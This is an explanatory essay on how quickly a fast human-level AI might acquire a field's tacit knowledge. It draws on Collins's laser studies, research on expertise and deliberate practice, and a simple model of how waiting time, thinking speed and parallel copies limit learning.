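# How quickly could a human-level AI acquire the tacit knowledge of a field?

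## What is tacit knowledge, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows how to do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Surgeons, machinists and research mathematicians all have it, and people usually need years of practice to acquire it. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down as text, rules or formulas. The distinction comes from twentieth-century philosophy. It matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because a computer can read a field's whole literature very quickly but may still lack what the field's practitioners never wrote down.

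### Copying a laser

The best-known case of tacit knowledge comes from *The TEA Set*, in which the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. The hard part is sending an even electrical discharge through gas at that pressure, because electricity tends to jump across in an arc. A Canadian defense laboratory first succeeded in 1968, kept the device secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

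In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked there. Two people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

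The laboratories with working lasers did not understand them well enough to know what to tell visitors. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it could not do. Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. Conversely, one laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought insignificant.

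The study supports only a limited conclusion about whether text is enough, because many of the early articles were written to claim priority and deliberately left things out. The British universities also saw each other as competitors. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but when Collins wrote, the first laboratory to try following it had not yet succeeded or failed, and it had begun by phoning the people who wrote it. Collins also allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Reinvention is a way to get tacit knowledge without a teacher, and a fast-thinking AI might use it more often than people do, provided it has a laboratory where it can learn from failed attempts.

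Sometimes nobody can fully explain what makes a process work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly the vibration of a sapphire crystal dies away, which no Western group managed to repeat for about 20 years. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after an exchange of visits and a last week of work beside a Russian colleague. An essay on the blog Nintil quotes a description of one of his tricks, which was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some people's skin turned out to have the right grease. The same essay discusses Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons. Manufacturers who tried to make it again decades later had the original instructions and could talk to the original workers, but it still took them years and millions of dollars because the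 process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether a detail counts as knowledge if nobody realizes it matters. Its example is another detail of the laser, a short electrical lead that builders copied from earlier models without realizing that its length mattered, so it is hard to say who knew it. The objection seems right as philosophy, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, since the AI would have to discover the detail either way. It could not do so by questioning experts, but it might by examining the apparatus or running experiments.

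### Knowing how and knowing that

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell." His standard example was the cyclist, who stays upright without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains that the rider relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and rides worse when attending to the acts themselves. Polanyi thought that expert judgment works the same way. A medical student can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until the student has learned to apply them at the bedside. Similarly, a specialist needs years of practice to classify insects well.

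Polanyi also had laboratory evidence. In one experiment, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they picked the wrong ones.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar view by a logical argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. So knowing how to do something cannot consist entirely of knowing that certain things are true.

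On both accounts, tacit knowledge can be learned and need not remain mysterious. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Polanyi described how an intelligent pupil learns through effort something the teacher could not say. Both accounts require a capable learner to practice, but they leave open how much practice an AI would need and how fast it could get it.

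### Collins's three kinds

Collins later came to think that his laser study had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. The distinction is useful here because each kind would require something different of an AI.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but have not told. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it "tacit for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. He now puts much of what the laser builders knew in this category. In a medical example from Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a doctor running late fails to notice that a patient is annoyed, though the patient could have said so. To get this kind of knowledge, an AI needs access to people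 and good questions to ask them. It might think of ten thousand questions overnight, but the experts would still answer at human speed, if they chose to answer.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can make it explicit in principle. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his favorite example, Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which says that a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody can ride by working that out, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. To acquire this kind of knowledge, an AI would therefore need a body or instruments, plus either a good theory of the task or many physical attempts.

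Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living or working in that community. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on what other road users expect. Henry's example is a patient's judgment that her new doctor was kinder than her old one, which depends on what counts as kindness in a doctor. Collins holds that, as far as anyone can now foresee, nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit, though he says he is not making a prophecy.

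Collins has since applied the idea to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper looked professional, but the physicists decided it was not worth following up. Collins and Thorne argue that such decisions rest largely on talk within closed groups of experts, which language models miss because they learn from writing. The example is weak support for this argument, because several of the physicists' reasons were that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the author had few accomplishments, which a system could largely check from public records. Still, people at the frontier of a field settle a lot in conversation before anyone writes it up, and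 an AI would have to be included in those conversations. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allows that systems able to understand speech and recognize objects well enough might one day acquire the equivalent of a human upbringing, so even he does not treat this as a barrier in principle.

Most real skills mix all three kinds. The classification sorts knowledge by whether people can write it down, not by how easily machines can learn it. Henry doubted that anyone could build a machine to reliably recognize a rash that changed its shape, color and place on the body, because no explicit procedure covers all the cases. Image-recognition systems have since learned a good deal of this type of judgment from labeled photographs, without anyone giving them a rule.

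### How present AI systems learn

Those systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs improve by some measure. In the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training adjusts it to favor whatever led to success. David Hugh-Jones (2025) explains in *Training AI will take longer than you think* that next-word training rewards the answer "4" to "2 + 2" because many people have written it, while reinforcement learning rewards it because it is correct.

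In-context learning is when a model adapts to examples or instructions within one session. It does not change the model's weights, so the model does not keep what it learned unless someone saves it in another form. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can recognize giraffes after seeing one picture is very sample-efficient at that task.

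People disagree about whether any of this yields tacit knowledge. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that current systems cannot acquire it because they learn from documented data. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in at least one sense that philosophers have defined. The Brookings argument is incomplete, because documents often show skill that their authors never described. Hugh-Jones, who is otherwise skeptical about quick progress, points out that anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets an inarticulate feel for its culture. How much of a profession can be learned this way is a separate and harder question.

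### The forecasting question and the speed argument

Suppose someone builds a human-level AI, one that does and learns mental work about as well as a capable person, and it thinks many times faster than a person. It is given everything written about a field it has never practiced. How much calendar time would pass before it was as competent as an experienced practitioner? "Very quickly" means days or months. We are not assuming that today's models fit this description.

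How quickly AI could acquire tacit knowledge affects forecasts of when it will master fields other than AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would get better at benchmarks, but that skill in other domains would have to wait for real-world use and the data it brings. This contradicts what Reed calls "almost the default story of AI progress," in which AI far beyond human ability in every domain arrives shortly after AI takes over AI research. Hugh-Jones makes a related distinction between "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which reasons and learns as well as a person, and "economic AGI," which can do every job as well as a person. He expects AI to master fields slowly, one after another, as people do when they spend years specializing. If a fast human-level AI could pick up a field's tacit knowledge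 in weeks, the gap between his two milestones would be too short to matter much. If it needed years, forecasters should expect AI to master medicine or manufacturing years after it masters AI research.

The argument that an AI could acquire tacit knowledge very quickly is simple arithmetic. If the AI thinks s times faster than a person, it would need 10/s years to gain the experience that takes a person ten years. At s = 100, that is about five weeks.

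The result depends heavily on s, and the published figures are suppositions or forecasts. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, which would reduce ten years to four months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work* discusses a forecast of a model in 2030 that thinks only five times as fast, which would reduce ten years to two. But the same forecast has at least a million copies running in parallel. In one day they would do nearly 14,000 years of work at human speed, so if each copy could learn from what all the others had done, the low value of s would hardly matter.

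The arithmetic is sound, but it takes a good deal for granted:

1. Ten years is about the right starting figure. People may spend much of that time on routine work that teaches them little, in which case the argument overstates the time needed.
2. Experience consists mostly of thinking. In many fields each practice case includes waiting time (w), while a patient recovers or a crop grows, and faster thought does not shorten it.
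3. The AI's ability to learn carries over to fields unlike those it learned before.
4. The AI has some way to get whatever the field's texts leave out.
5. The AI needs no more practice cases than a person does. The ratio of the two is its relative data need (r), and the argument sets it at 1.
6. What the AI learns on the job stays learned, without damage to its earlier skills.
7. Practice cases are available, in the world or in a good enough simulation, as fast as the AI can use them. At s = 100 it would want ten years' worth of cases in five weeks.

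The third, fifth and sixth of these follow from a strict definition of human-level AI, since a system that learned much worse than a person would not qualify. People can still dispute whether the systems that forecasters expect in the next few years will meet that definition, or will match people at most mental work but need more time and data to learn new work. Waiting time and the supply of cases are a problem even for an AI that meets the definition.

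## How long do people take to become experts, and what sets the pace?

The usual estimate is about ten years. It comes from chess, where tournament ratings let researchers measure skill precisely. The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase observed in 1973 that nobody had become a grandmaster "with less than about a decade's intense preparation with the game." *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) quotes this and collects similar findings from music, mathematics, tennis and swimming. Composers took about 20 years on average from the start of their musical studies to their first outstanding piece.

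Ten years is not a strict minimum. Magnus Carlsen, later the world champion, played his first tournament at eight and a half and became a grandmaster less than five years later. The ten-year figure also describes people who compete internationally, while the forecasting question concerns only the competence of an experienced practitioner. Anderson (1982) estimated that reaching reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice. That is under three weeks of full-time work, though most professions require many such skills.

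### What experts have learned

A chess master who looks at a position from a real game for a few seconds can put nearly all the pieces back from memory, while weaker players cannot. If the pieces are arranged at random, most of the master's advantage disappears, so masters do not simply have better memories. Simon and Chase concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and recall what each group usually means and which moves suit it. They thought a master's knowledge was about as large as an adult's vocabulary, which also takes about a decade to learn.

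The often-cited estimate that a master knows 50,000 chunks is only an order-of-magnitude figure, and critics have disputed the computer simulations behind it. The theory itself has held up better. *Expert Chess Memory* describes a later experiment whose results closely matched those of Chase and Simon's 1973 study, except that its masters used much larger chunks than the one master in that study. To explain the difference, the paper adds larger memory structures, called templates, to the theory.

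Experts in other occupations seem to work in a similar way. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) summarizes research by the psychologist Gary Klein on how firefighters and others make decisions. An experienced firefighter who recognizes a typical garage fire also has a sense of what to aim for, what to watch and what should happen next. If something unexpected happens, he may have to imagine how the fire developed and what each action would do. Novices have to reason through most situations, and often do it badly because they do not know which details matter.

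On this account, much tacit knowledge is a large store of patterns that the expert has never listed. Fifty thousand patterns would take up very little computer storage, but finding out which ones matter and what to do about each is slow.

Anderson's theory describes how practice turns stated facts into skill. A beginner recalls a rule and works out how to apply it, one step at a time. With practice, the mind merges several steps into one and builds the facts into the procedure, so the learner no longer has to recall them. Further practice teaches the learner when the procedure applies. This would explain why Ryle's weak chess player could memorize every maxim and still play badly. It also implies that an AI that had read all the maxims would need practice too, unless its reading had already given it something equivalent.

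### How many hours, and of what kind?

Ericsson and colleagues argued that the important quantity is deliberate practice, activities designed specifically to improve performance. They distinguished it from play and from work, in which people rely on methods they already know because mistakes have serious consequences.

Their main evidence came from the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors there nominated violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of those students took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. All 30 estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in each year since they began. By age 18, the nominated students had practiced for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists for 5,301 and the future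 music teachers for 3,420.

The students estimated these hours from memory. When they also kept diaries for a week, they recorded about five hours less practice than they had estimated for a typical week. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with interviewers who did not know which group each violinist belonged to, and did not find that practice hours rose with each level of skill. Practice still had a substantial overall effect, but it was considerably smaller than in the original study.

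Chess players vary even more in how much practice they need. Campitelli and Gobet, in *The Role of Practice in Chess*, surveyed 104 players in Argentina about their hours of study and play. Among those who had reached master level, which is well below grandmaster, the fastest had needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608 (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*). The average was about 11,000. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. A forecaster who assumes that an AI needs as much practice as a person should therefore specify how fast a learner they have in mind, because the hours needed varied nearly eightfold among these masters alone.

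In the same survey, hours spent playing and studying with others predicted a player's rating better than hours spent alone, which casts doubt on the idea that solitary study is the best kind of practice. One plausible reason is that opponents find weaknesses the player has not noticed, and often discuss the game afterwards.

Macnamara et al. (2014) combined 88 studies of deliberate practice, covering 11,135 people. Hambrick and colleagues report that, after a later correction, differences in practice statistically accounted for 14% of the variance in performance between people. The figure was 24% for games, 23% for music, 20% for sports, 5% for education and only 1% for the professions.

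The last figure is uncertain because it rests on seven results from 321 people, in occupations as different as programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and selling insurance. Macnamara et al. suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in such jobs, or that people may have come to the studies with different amounts of prior knowledge. The figure also doesn't measure how much professionals gain from training. Hambrick and colleagues stress that practice can improve everyone enormously while explaining little of the differences between people. In one early experiment, a student went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

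Ericsson replied that 87 of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues answered that he had cited several of those studies, including some of his own, as evidence for his view. They seem right that his original claim, that practice largely accounts for differences in performance, was too strong. But his distinction between practice and mere experience doesn't depend on that claim and is useful for the question about AI.

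Years on the job can be a poor measure of how much experience a skill requires. In one study, typesetters with around ten years of experience improved by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus for higher performance. Some of that was probably extra effort rather than extra skill, but their decade at work had still left a great deal of room for improvement.

### The power law of practice

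People improve quickly at first and then more slowly. According to the power law of practice, which Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, tried to explain with a theory of how people build up chunks, the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of times someone has done it:

T = A × N^(−b)

Here T is the time taken on the Nth attempt, A is the time the formula gives for the first attempt, and b measures how fast the learner improves.

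For example, Bagayoko (2010) reproduces a chart of times for a problem-solving task. The fifth attempt took 210 units of time, the tenth 141 and the twentieth 97. Each doubling of practice cut the time by about a third, which gives a b of about 0.56 and an A of about 520. The learner would need to reach roughly the 69th attempt to halve the time again, to about 48. But the first attempt took 991 units, nearly twice what the formula predicts, so it fits the beginning badly.

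Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) disputed the law in *The Power Law Repealed*, arguing that it is partly a product of averaging. If each person's time falls exponentially, every attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement. But if people learn at different rates, the average of their curves will look more like a power law than any individual curve does. They fitted both formulas to data from 475 people in 24 experiments, and the exponential fitted better wherever the data had not been averaged.

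If they are right, the long tail of slow improvement is partly an illusion, and a single learner gets close to its limit after fewer attempts than the power law implies. That would be mildly good news for anyone hoping to train an AI quickly. Both curves measure practice in attempts, not calendar time. But they mostly describe how fast people do a fixed task, and are much less useful for estimating how many cases a doctor must see before she can judge an unusual one.

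### When experience produces good judgment

Some people practice an occupation for decades without becoming much better at it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They came from opposing sides. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often experts go wrong, and Klein for showing how well they often do. They agreed on two conditions:

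- The environment must be regular enough to learn, so that things the expert can observe reliably indicate what will happen or what to do.
- The expert must have had a good chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Forecasters use the same kinds of evidence every day, make a definite prediction and soon find out whether it was right. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because the evidence available to a stock picker is almost useless for predicting a share's future price. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasting fails it too. An environment can be regular without being certain. In poker, for example, the best play often loses, but players can learn it because it does better than other plays over many hands.

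The meta-analysis gives this some support. In its original figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance at highly predictable activities such as running, 12% at moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% at unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency.

The two conditions have different consequences for AI. If the environment is not regular, thinking faster will not help, but there is also little human expertise to catch up with. An AI could match experienced stock pickers quite soon, because they are not much better than novices. For the second condition, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of intelligence analysts, who face a different problem each time and may never learn whether they were right. This is partly because of how their work is organized. If an AI could compare the records of thousands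 of old assessments with what later happened, it might find regularities that no analyst has had the chance to learn.

Regular fields with slow feedback are therefore likely to be the hardest to master quickly. Experienced people in these fields do know more than beginners, and they learned it by waiting for results.

### Can training compress the years?

Ordinary work is an inefficient way to practice. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of a baseball batter, who may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of them relevant to a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred. Two training programs for the US military tested how much time this kind of concentrated practice could save in learning technical jobs.

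The first was SHERLOCK, a computer tutor for Air Force technicians who maintained electronics from the F-15 fighter. The technicians tested faulty aircraft parts on a large test station, and the hardest part of their job was finding the fault when the station itself broke down. It broke down too rarely for junior technicians to get much practice. SHERLOCK simulated the station, gave trainees a series of faults to find and offered hints when they got stuck.

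In the evaluation, one group of junior technicians used SHERLOCK for 20 to 25 hours while a comparable group did their normal duties. Both groups worked through troubleshooting problems before and after this period. *SHERLOCK: A Coached Practice Environment for an Electronics Troubleshooting Job* (Lesgold et al., 1992) reported that the tutored group improved about as much as technicians normally did in four years on the job. Four years of full-time work is about 8,000 hours, so the tutored group needed roughly 0.3% of the time.

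That ratio overstates the compression. The trainees had already finished their technical schooling and knew the workplace. The test covered the skill SHERLOCK taught, on the same equipment, and left out everything else a technician learns in four years. The tutor also taught tacit knowledge that its designers had spent a long time drawing out of experts by asking how they found faults. An AI new to a field would have to do that work itself or have someone do it.

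The Digital Tutor covered much more of a job. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it to train Navy information systems technicians, who run and repair ships' computer networks. Its developers modeled the software on how expert human tutors taught students one to one. New sailors took a 16-week course in which they worked through a long series of realistic problems.

Fletcher and Morrison (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor course with 12 graduates of a 35-week conventional course and 12 technicians with an average of about nine years' experience in the fleet. The Digital Tutor graduates did much better than both other groups on a written knowledge test and were also better at finding and fixing faults in working networks. At 40 hours a week, their course took about 640 hours, while the experienced technicians had worked roughly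 18,000 hours.

With only 12 people in each group, the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison also favored the new graduates in some ways, because they had just spent four months on the tested skills, while the experienced technicians had spent much of their nine years on other duties and perhaps on older systems. Nobody tested whether the graduates could manage a team or keep a ship's network running through a long deployment. The result is still strong evidence that much of what people take years to learn at work does not inherently require years, since the graduates were ordinary people thinking at ordinary speed.

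Both programs relied on someone who already knew what good performance looked like and could build suitable problems. Both also taught skills in which a trainee soon finds out whether a repair has worked. Such a course would be much harder to build for a job whose results take years to appear.

### Where the ten years go

Much of the time people take to become experts goes to rest and other activities. Ericsson and colleagues reviewed studies comparing one to eight hours of practice a day, which found essentially no benefit beyond four hours. The two better groups of Berlin violinists practiced alone for about three and a half hours a day, in sessions of about 80 minutes, and slept 60 hours a week, including afternoon naps. They had practiced much less as children. The best violinists accumulated 7,410 hours between ages 8 and 18, or about two hours a day. Practicing around the clock, they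 would have reached that total in about ten months.

An AI does not get tired, so it could save most of this time even if it thought no faster than a person. But people remember more when they spread practice out, so some of the time between sessions may help them learn. An AI may or may not need similar gaps.

In ordinary jobs, much of the working day also teaches little. A technician does familiar routine work while waiting for an instructive fault. SHERLOCK and the Digital Tutor suggest that well-chosen cases can remove most of this unproductive time. Trainers can create a broken network whenever they need one, but they can't speed up results that take years to appear, such as a patient's health over the next decade. Old records help only if someone kept them and they include the details that mattered.

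The remaining time is spent on practice, and how much of that is thinking depends on the field. Chess practice is nearly all thinking, and players need an average of 11,000 hours of it to reach master level. Judging by the Digital Tutor, network repair may take a few hundred hours of practice, including the time the equipment takes to respond. A violinist's practice also involves close attention and judgment, but she has to play the notes to hear them, so thinking faster would not shorten her practice much.

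## How much time would faster thinking save?

An AI that thought 100 times faster than a person would still have to wait to see the results of its actions, as a technician waits for a network to restart to see whether a repair worked. The time it saved would therefore depend on how much of a person's practice time is spent waiting.

### A simple model

Suppose that people learn a skill by working through practice cases, such as patients, chess games or faulty networks. The time an AI needs to learn the same skill is then roughly:

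T = r × n × (c/s + w) / k

- n is the number of cases a person needs.
- c is the time a person spends thinking about each case, and w is the waiting time for each case.
- s is the speed factor, so the AI spends c/s thinking about each case.
- r is the relative data need. At r = 10, the AI needs ten times as many cases as a person.
- k is the number of cases the AI works on at once, for example by running k copies of itself.

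We can set r and k to 1 for now and consider a skill that takes a person 10,000 hours of practice, including waiting. If there is no waiting, an AI with s = 100 needs 100 hours. If a tenth of the practice is waiting, the thinking drops from 9,000 hours to 90 but the waiting still takes 1,000, for a total of 1,090 hours, or about 45 days. If half is waiting, the total is 50 + 5,000 = 5,050 hours, or about seven months.

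| Share of practice spent waiting | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | 4 days | 10 hours | Almost no time |
| One tenth | 79 days | 45 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Half | 229 days | 210 days | 209 days | 208 days |

The bottom row illustrates Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, no improvement to the rest can make the whole job more than 1/f times as fast. If half the practice is spent waiting, faster thinking can at most halve the total time. If a tenth is spent waiting, the limit is a factor of ten, and s = 100 already gives a factor of about nine. So whether AI will think 30 or 300 times faster than people matters a great deal for learning mathematics but very little for learning the violin.

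Seven months is still much less than the five years a person would need for 10,000 hours of practice at 2,000 hours a year. Most of the AI's advantage in the half-waiting case comes from working nights and weekends. That would reduce the five years to 14 months even at human speed, provided that the equipment or people it waits for are also available around the clock. On these assumptions, moderate waiting does not defeat the speed argument, but much longer waits or a large r would.

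### How fast do AI systems think?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024), he imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fall would seem to it to last hours. Such a mind would learn quickly from books, but to learn how teacups break, it would have to wait for each one to land. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions that such a mind could partly avoid this problem by being very small or living in a virtual world.

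Present systems are far slower than that. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about 1.33 tokens to a word (Thompson 2026, *Output per frontier AI model*). Alderson, who blogs about software development, recalls frontier models running at 30 to 60 tokens a second, or about 23 to 45 words, and writes that they have since sped up more quickly than he expected.

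How much faster than a person this is depends on the human activity chosen for comparison. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, assumes that people think at 10 words a second. At that rate, the older models thought only two to five times as fast as a person. But they wrote 34 to 68 times as fast as a person who types 40 words a minute. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared reading and writing speeds. He estimated that models worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He assumed the same range for the much more capable AI his essay is about, because larger models tend to run more slowly, better chips tend to run them faster, and the two effects had roughly canceled out until then.

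Words per second is a poor measure of learning speed. A model may write a thousand words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. It may also finish quickly but get the job wrong, and Alderson found that the time saved by using a fast model soon disappears if someone has to redo the work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, instead defines speed by finished work. An AI that is 30 times as fast as a top programmer completes its tasks in a thirtieth of the time, however many words it produces. The model above should define speed the same way, although the figure of 30 is part of the definition of a future system and nobody has measured it.

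In the scenario, 200,000 copies of an AI do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their speed in March 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of a better system think about 50 times as fast as people. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated what the hardware would allow and expected an average of around 20 times human thinking speed over 2027. All of these speeds are below the 100 in the worked example and well below Bostrom's 10,000. At s = 20, the 10,000-hour skill would take 21 days if none of those hours were spent waiting, 60 days if a tenth were, and 219 days if half were.

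Dean also calculated how a developer could trade speed against the number of copies. On 1,000 future chips, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If it ran only 1,000 copies and spread each group of ten across ten chips, each copy could produce 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the total output would be only about a fifteenth as large. A developer who wanted an AI to learn a field quickly would therefore have to decide whether fewer, faster copies would learn it sooner than many slower ones.

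### What the waiting consists of

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is an example of Amdahl's law. They suppose that AI speeds up the coding in AI research about 100 times, and estimate that research as a whole then goes only about five times as fast. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to discuss the results and choose the next experiment. If faster coding were the only gain, these figures would imply that about a fifth of the original research time went to work other than coding, but their estimate also includes some other gains.

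*AI 2027* makes a similar assumption about learning. Its AIs master coding first and are slower to acquire "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. The scenario attributes the delay to longer feedback loops and less data to learn from. Research taste is a good example of tacit knowledge, so even a scenario famous for predicting fast progress treats waiting for feedback as an obstacle to acquiring it.

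Amodei drew up a list of factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve. Several of them correspond to terms in the model:

- The speed of the outside world is w. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months, and experiments on people years.
- A lack of data limits how many cases the AI can get, whatever its speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
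- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's condition that an environment must be regular enough to learn.
- Laws and people's habits can add to the waiting or restrict the supply of cases, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

In a footnote, Amodei adds that the physical world will limit the rate of learning itself, whether a model learns in context or through training. But he expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time. For example, it might invent a laboratory method that replaces an experiment on live animals, which would reduce w directly. He thinks having many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology come ten or more times as fast, which is a large gain but small compared with the millions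 of fast copies he assumes.

Kaj Sotala was more optimistic in a 2016 preprint, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He responded to the objection that an AI must learn slowly because it has to interact with the world. He agreed that experts need feedback, but argued that they can get it from records. Chess players study a grandmaster's game by guessing each move before they look at it, and spend more time on this than on playing opponents. They can check each guess immediately, so w is close to zero. Sotala thought an AI could learn about social behavior similarly, by testing its predictions against the vast amount of conversation online. He expected mathematics and software security to need little contact with the outside world, while physics would probably need new experiments. He concluded that an AI might plausibly reach very high levels of capability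 within days or weeks.

The argument is stronger for learning to predict than for learning to act. A recorded negotiation shows how the other side responded to what the negotiator said, so an AI can check whether it would have predicted the response. But if the AI would have said something else, the recording can't show what would have happened next. A chess student can set up the position and try another move, but someone learning surgery or management from records can't test an alternative without a very good simulation.

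Sotala also points out that a fast thinker can analyze its experiences in more detail, which the simple model leaves out. An AI with s = 100 that waits an hour for a result can do a hundred hours of human thinking in the meantime. It could go back over earlier cases, work out what it expects to happen and why, and decide what to look for. If this helped the AI learn more from each case, speed would lower r even in fields where it could not lower w. The gain has to run out at some point because a case contains only so much information, and the particle physicists, for example, have already thought very hard about the data they have.

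### Running many copies

The figures so far assume that the AI needs as many cases as a person and takes them one at a time. If it needs ten times as many, every figure goes up tenfold. At s = 100, the 10,000-hour skill then takes 42 days with no waiting, 15 months if waiting takes up a tenth of a person's training time, and nearly six years if it takes up half. If the AI needs only a tenth as many cases as a person, those three times fall to ten hours, four and a half days and three weeks. A later section considers how many cases the AI might need relative to a person (r).

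Unlike faster thinking, running several copies also reduces the time spent waiting, because the copies can wait on many cases at once. In the formula, only the ratio r/k matters, so ten copies exactly make up for needing ten times as much experience. For a slow field with plentiful cases, more copies would help much more than faster thinking.

Dividing by k assumes that the cases are independent. Consider a made-up medical skill that takes 2,000 patients to learn, where each patient needs half an hour of thought and the result becomes clear after three months. Treating one patient at a time would mean 500 years of waiting. Doctors manage because they treat many patients at once, so their k is also above 1. An AI that treated all 2,000 at once would have every result in three months, but it would have made all its decisions before it could learn from any of the results.

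If the skill instead requires m rounds of practice, each building on the results of the round before, the total time cannot be less than:

m × (c/s + w)

If the medical AI needed 20 rounds of 100 patients each, it would take five years, however fast it thought and however many copies it ran. The time needed to learn a profession therefore depends heavily on how many rounds it requires. We can learn little about that number from human careers, because trainees see cases one after another for practical reasons, whether or not the later cases depend on the earlier ones.

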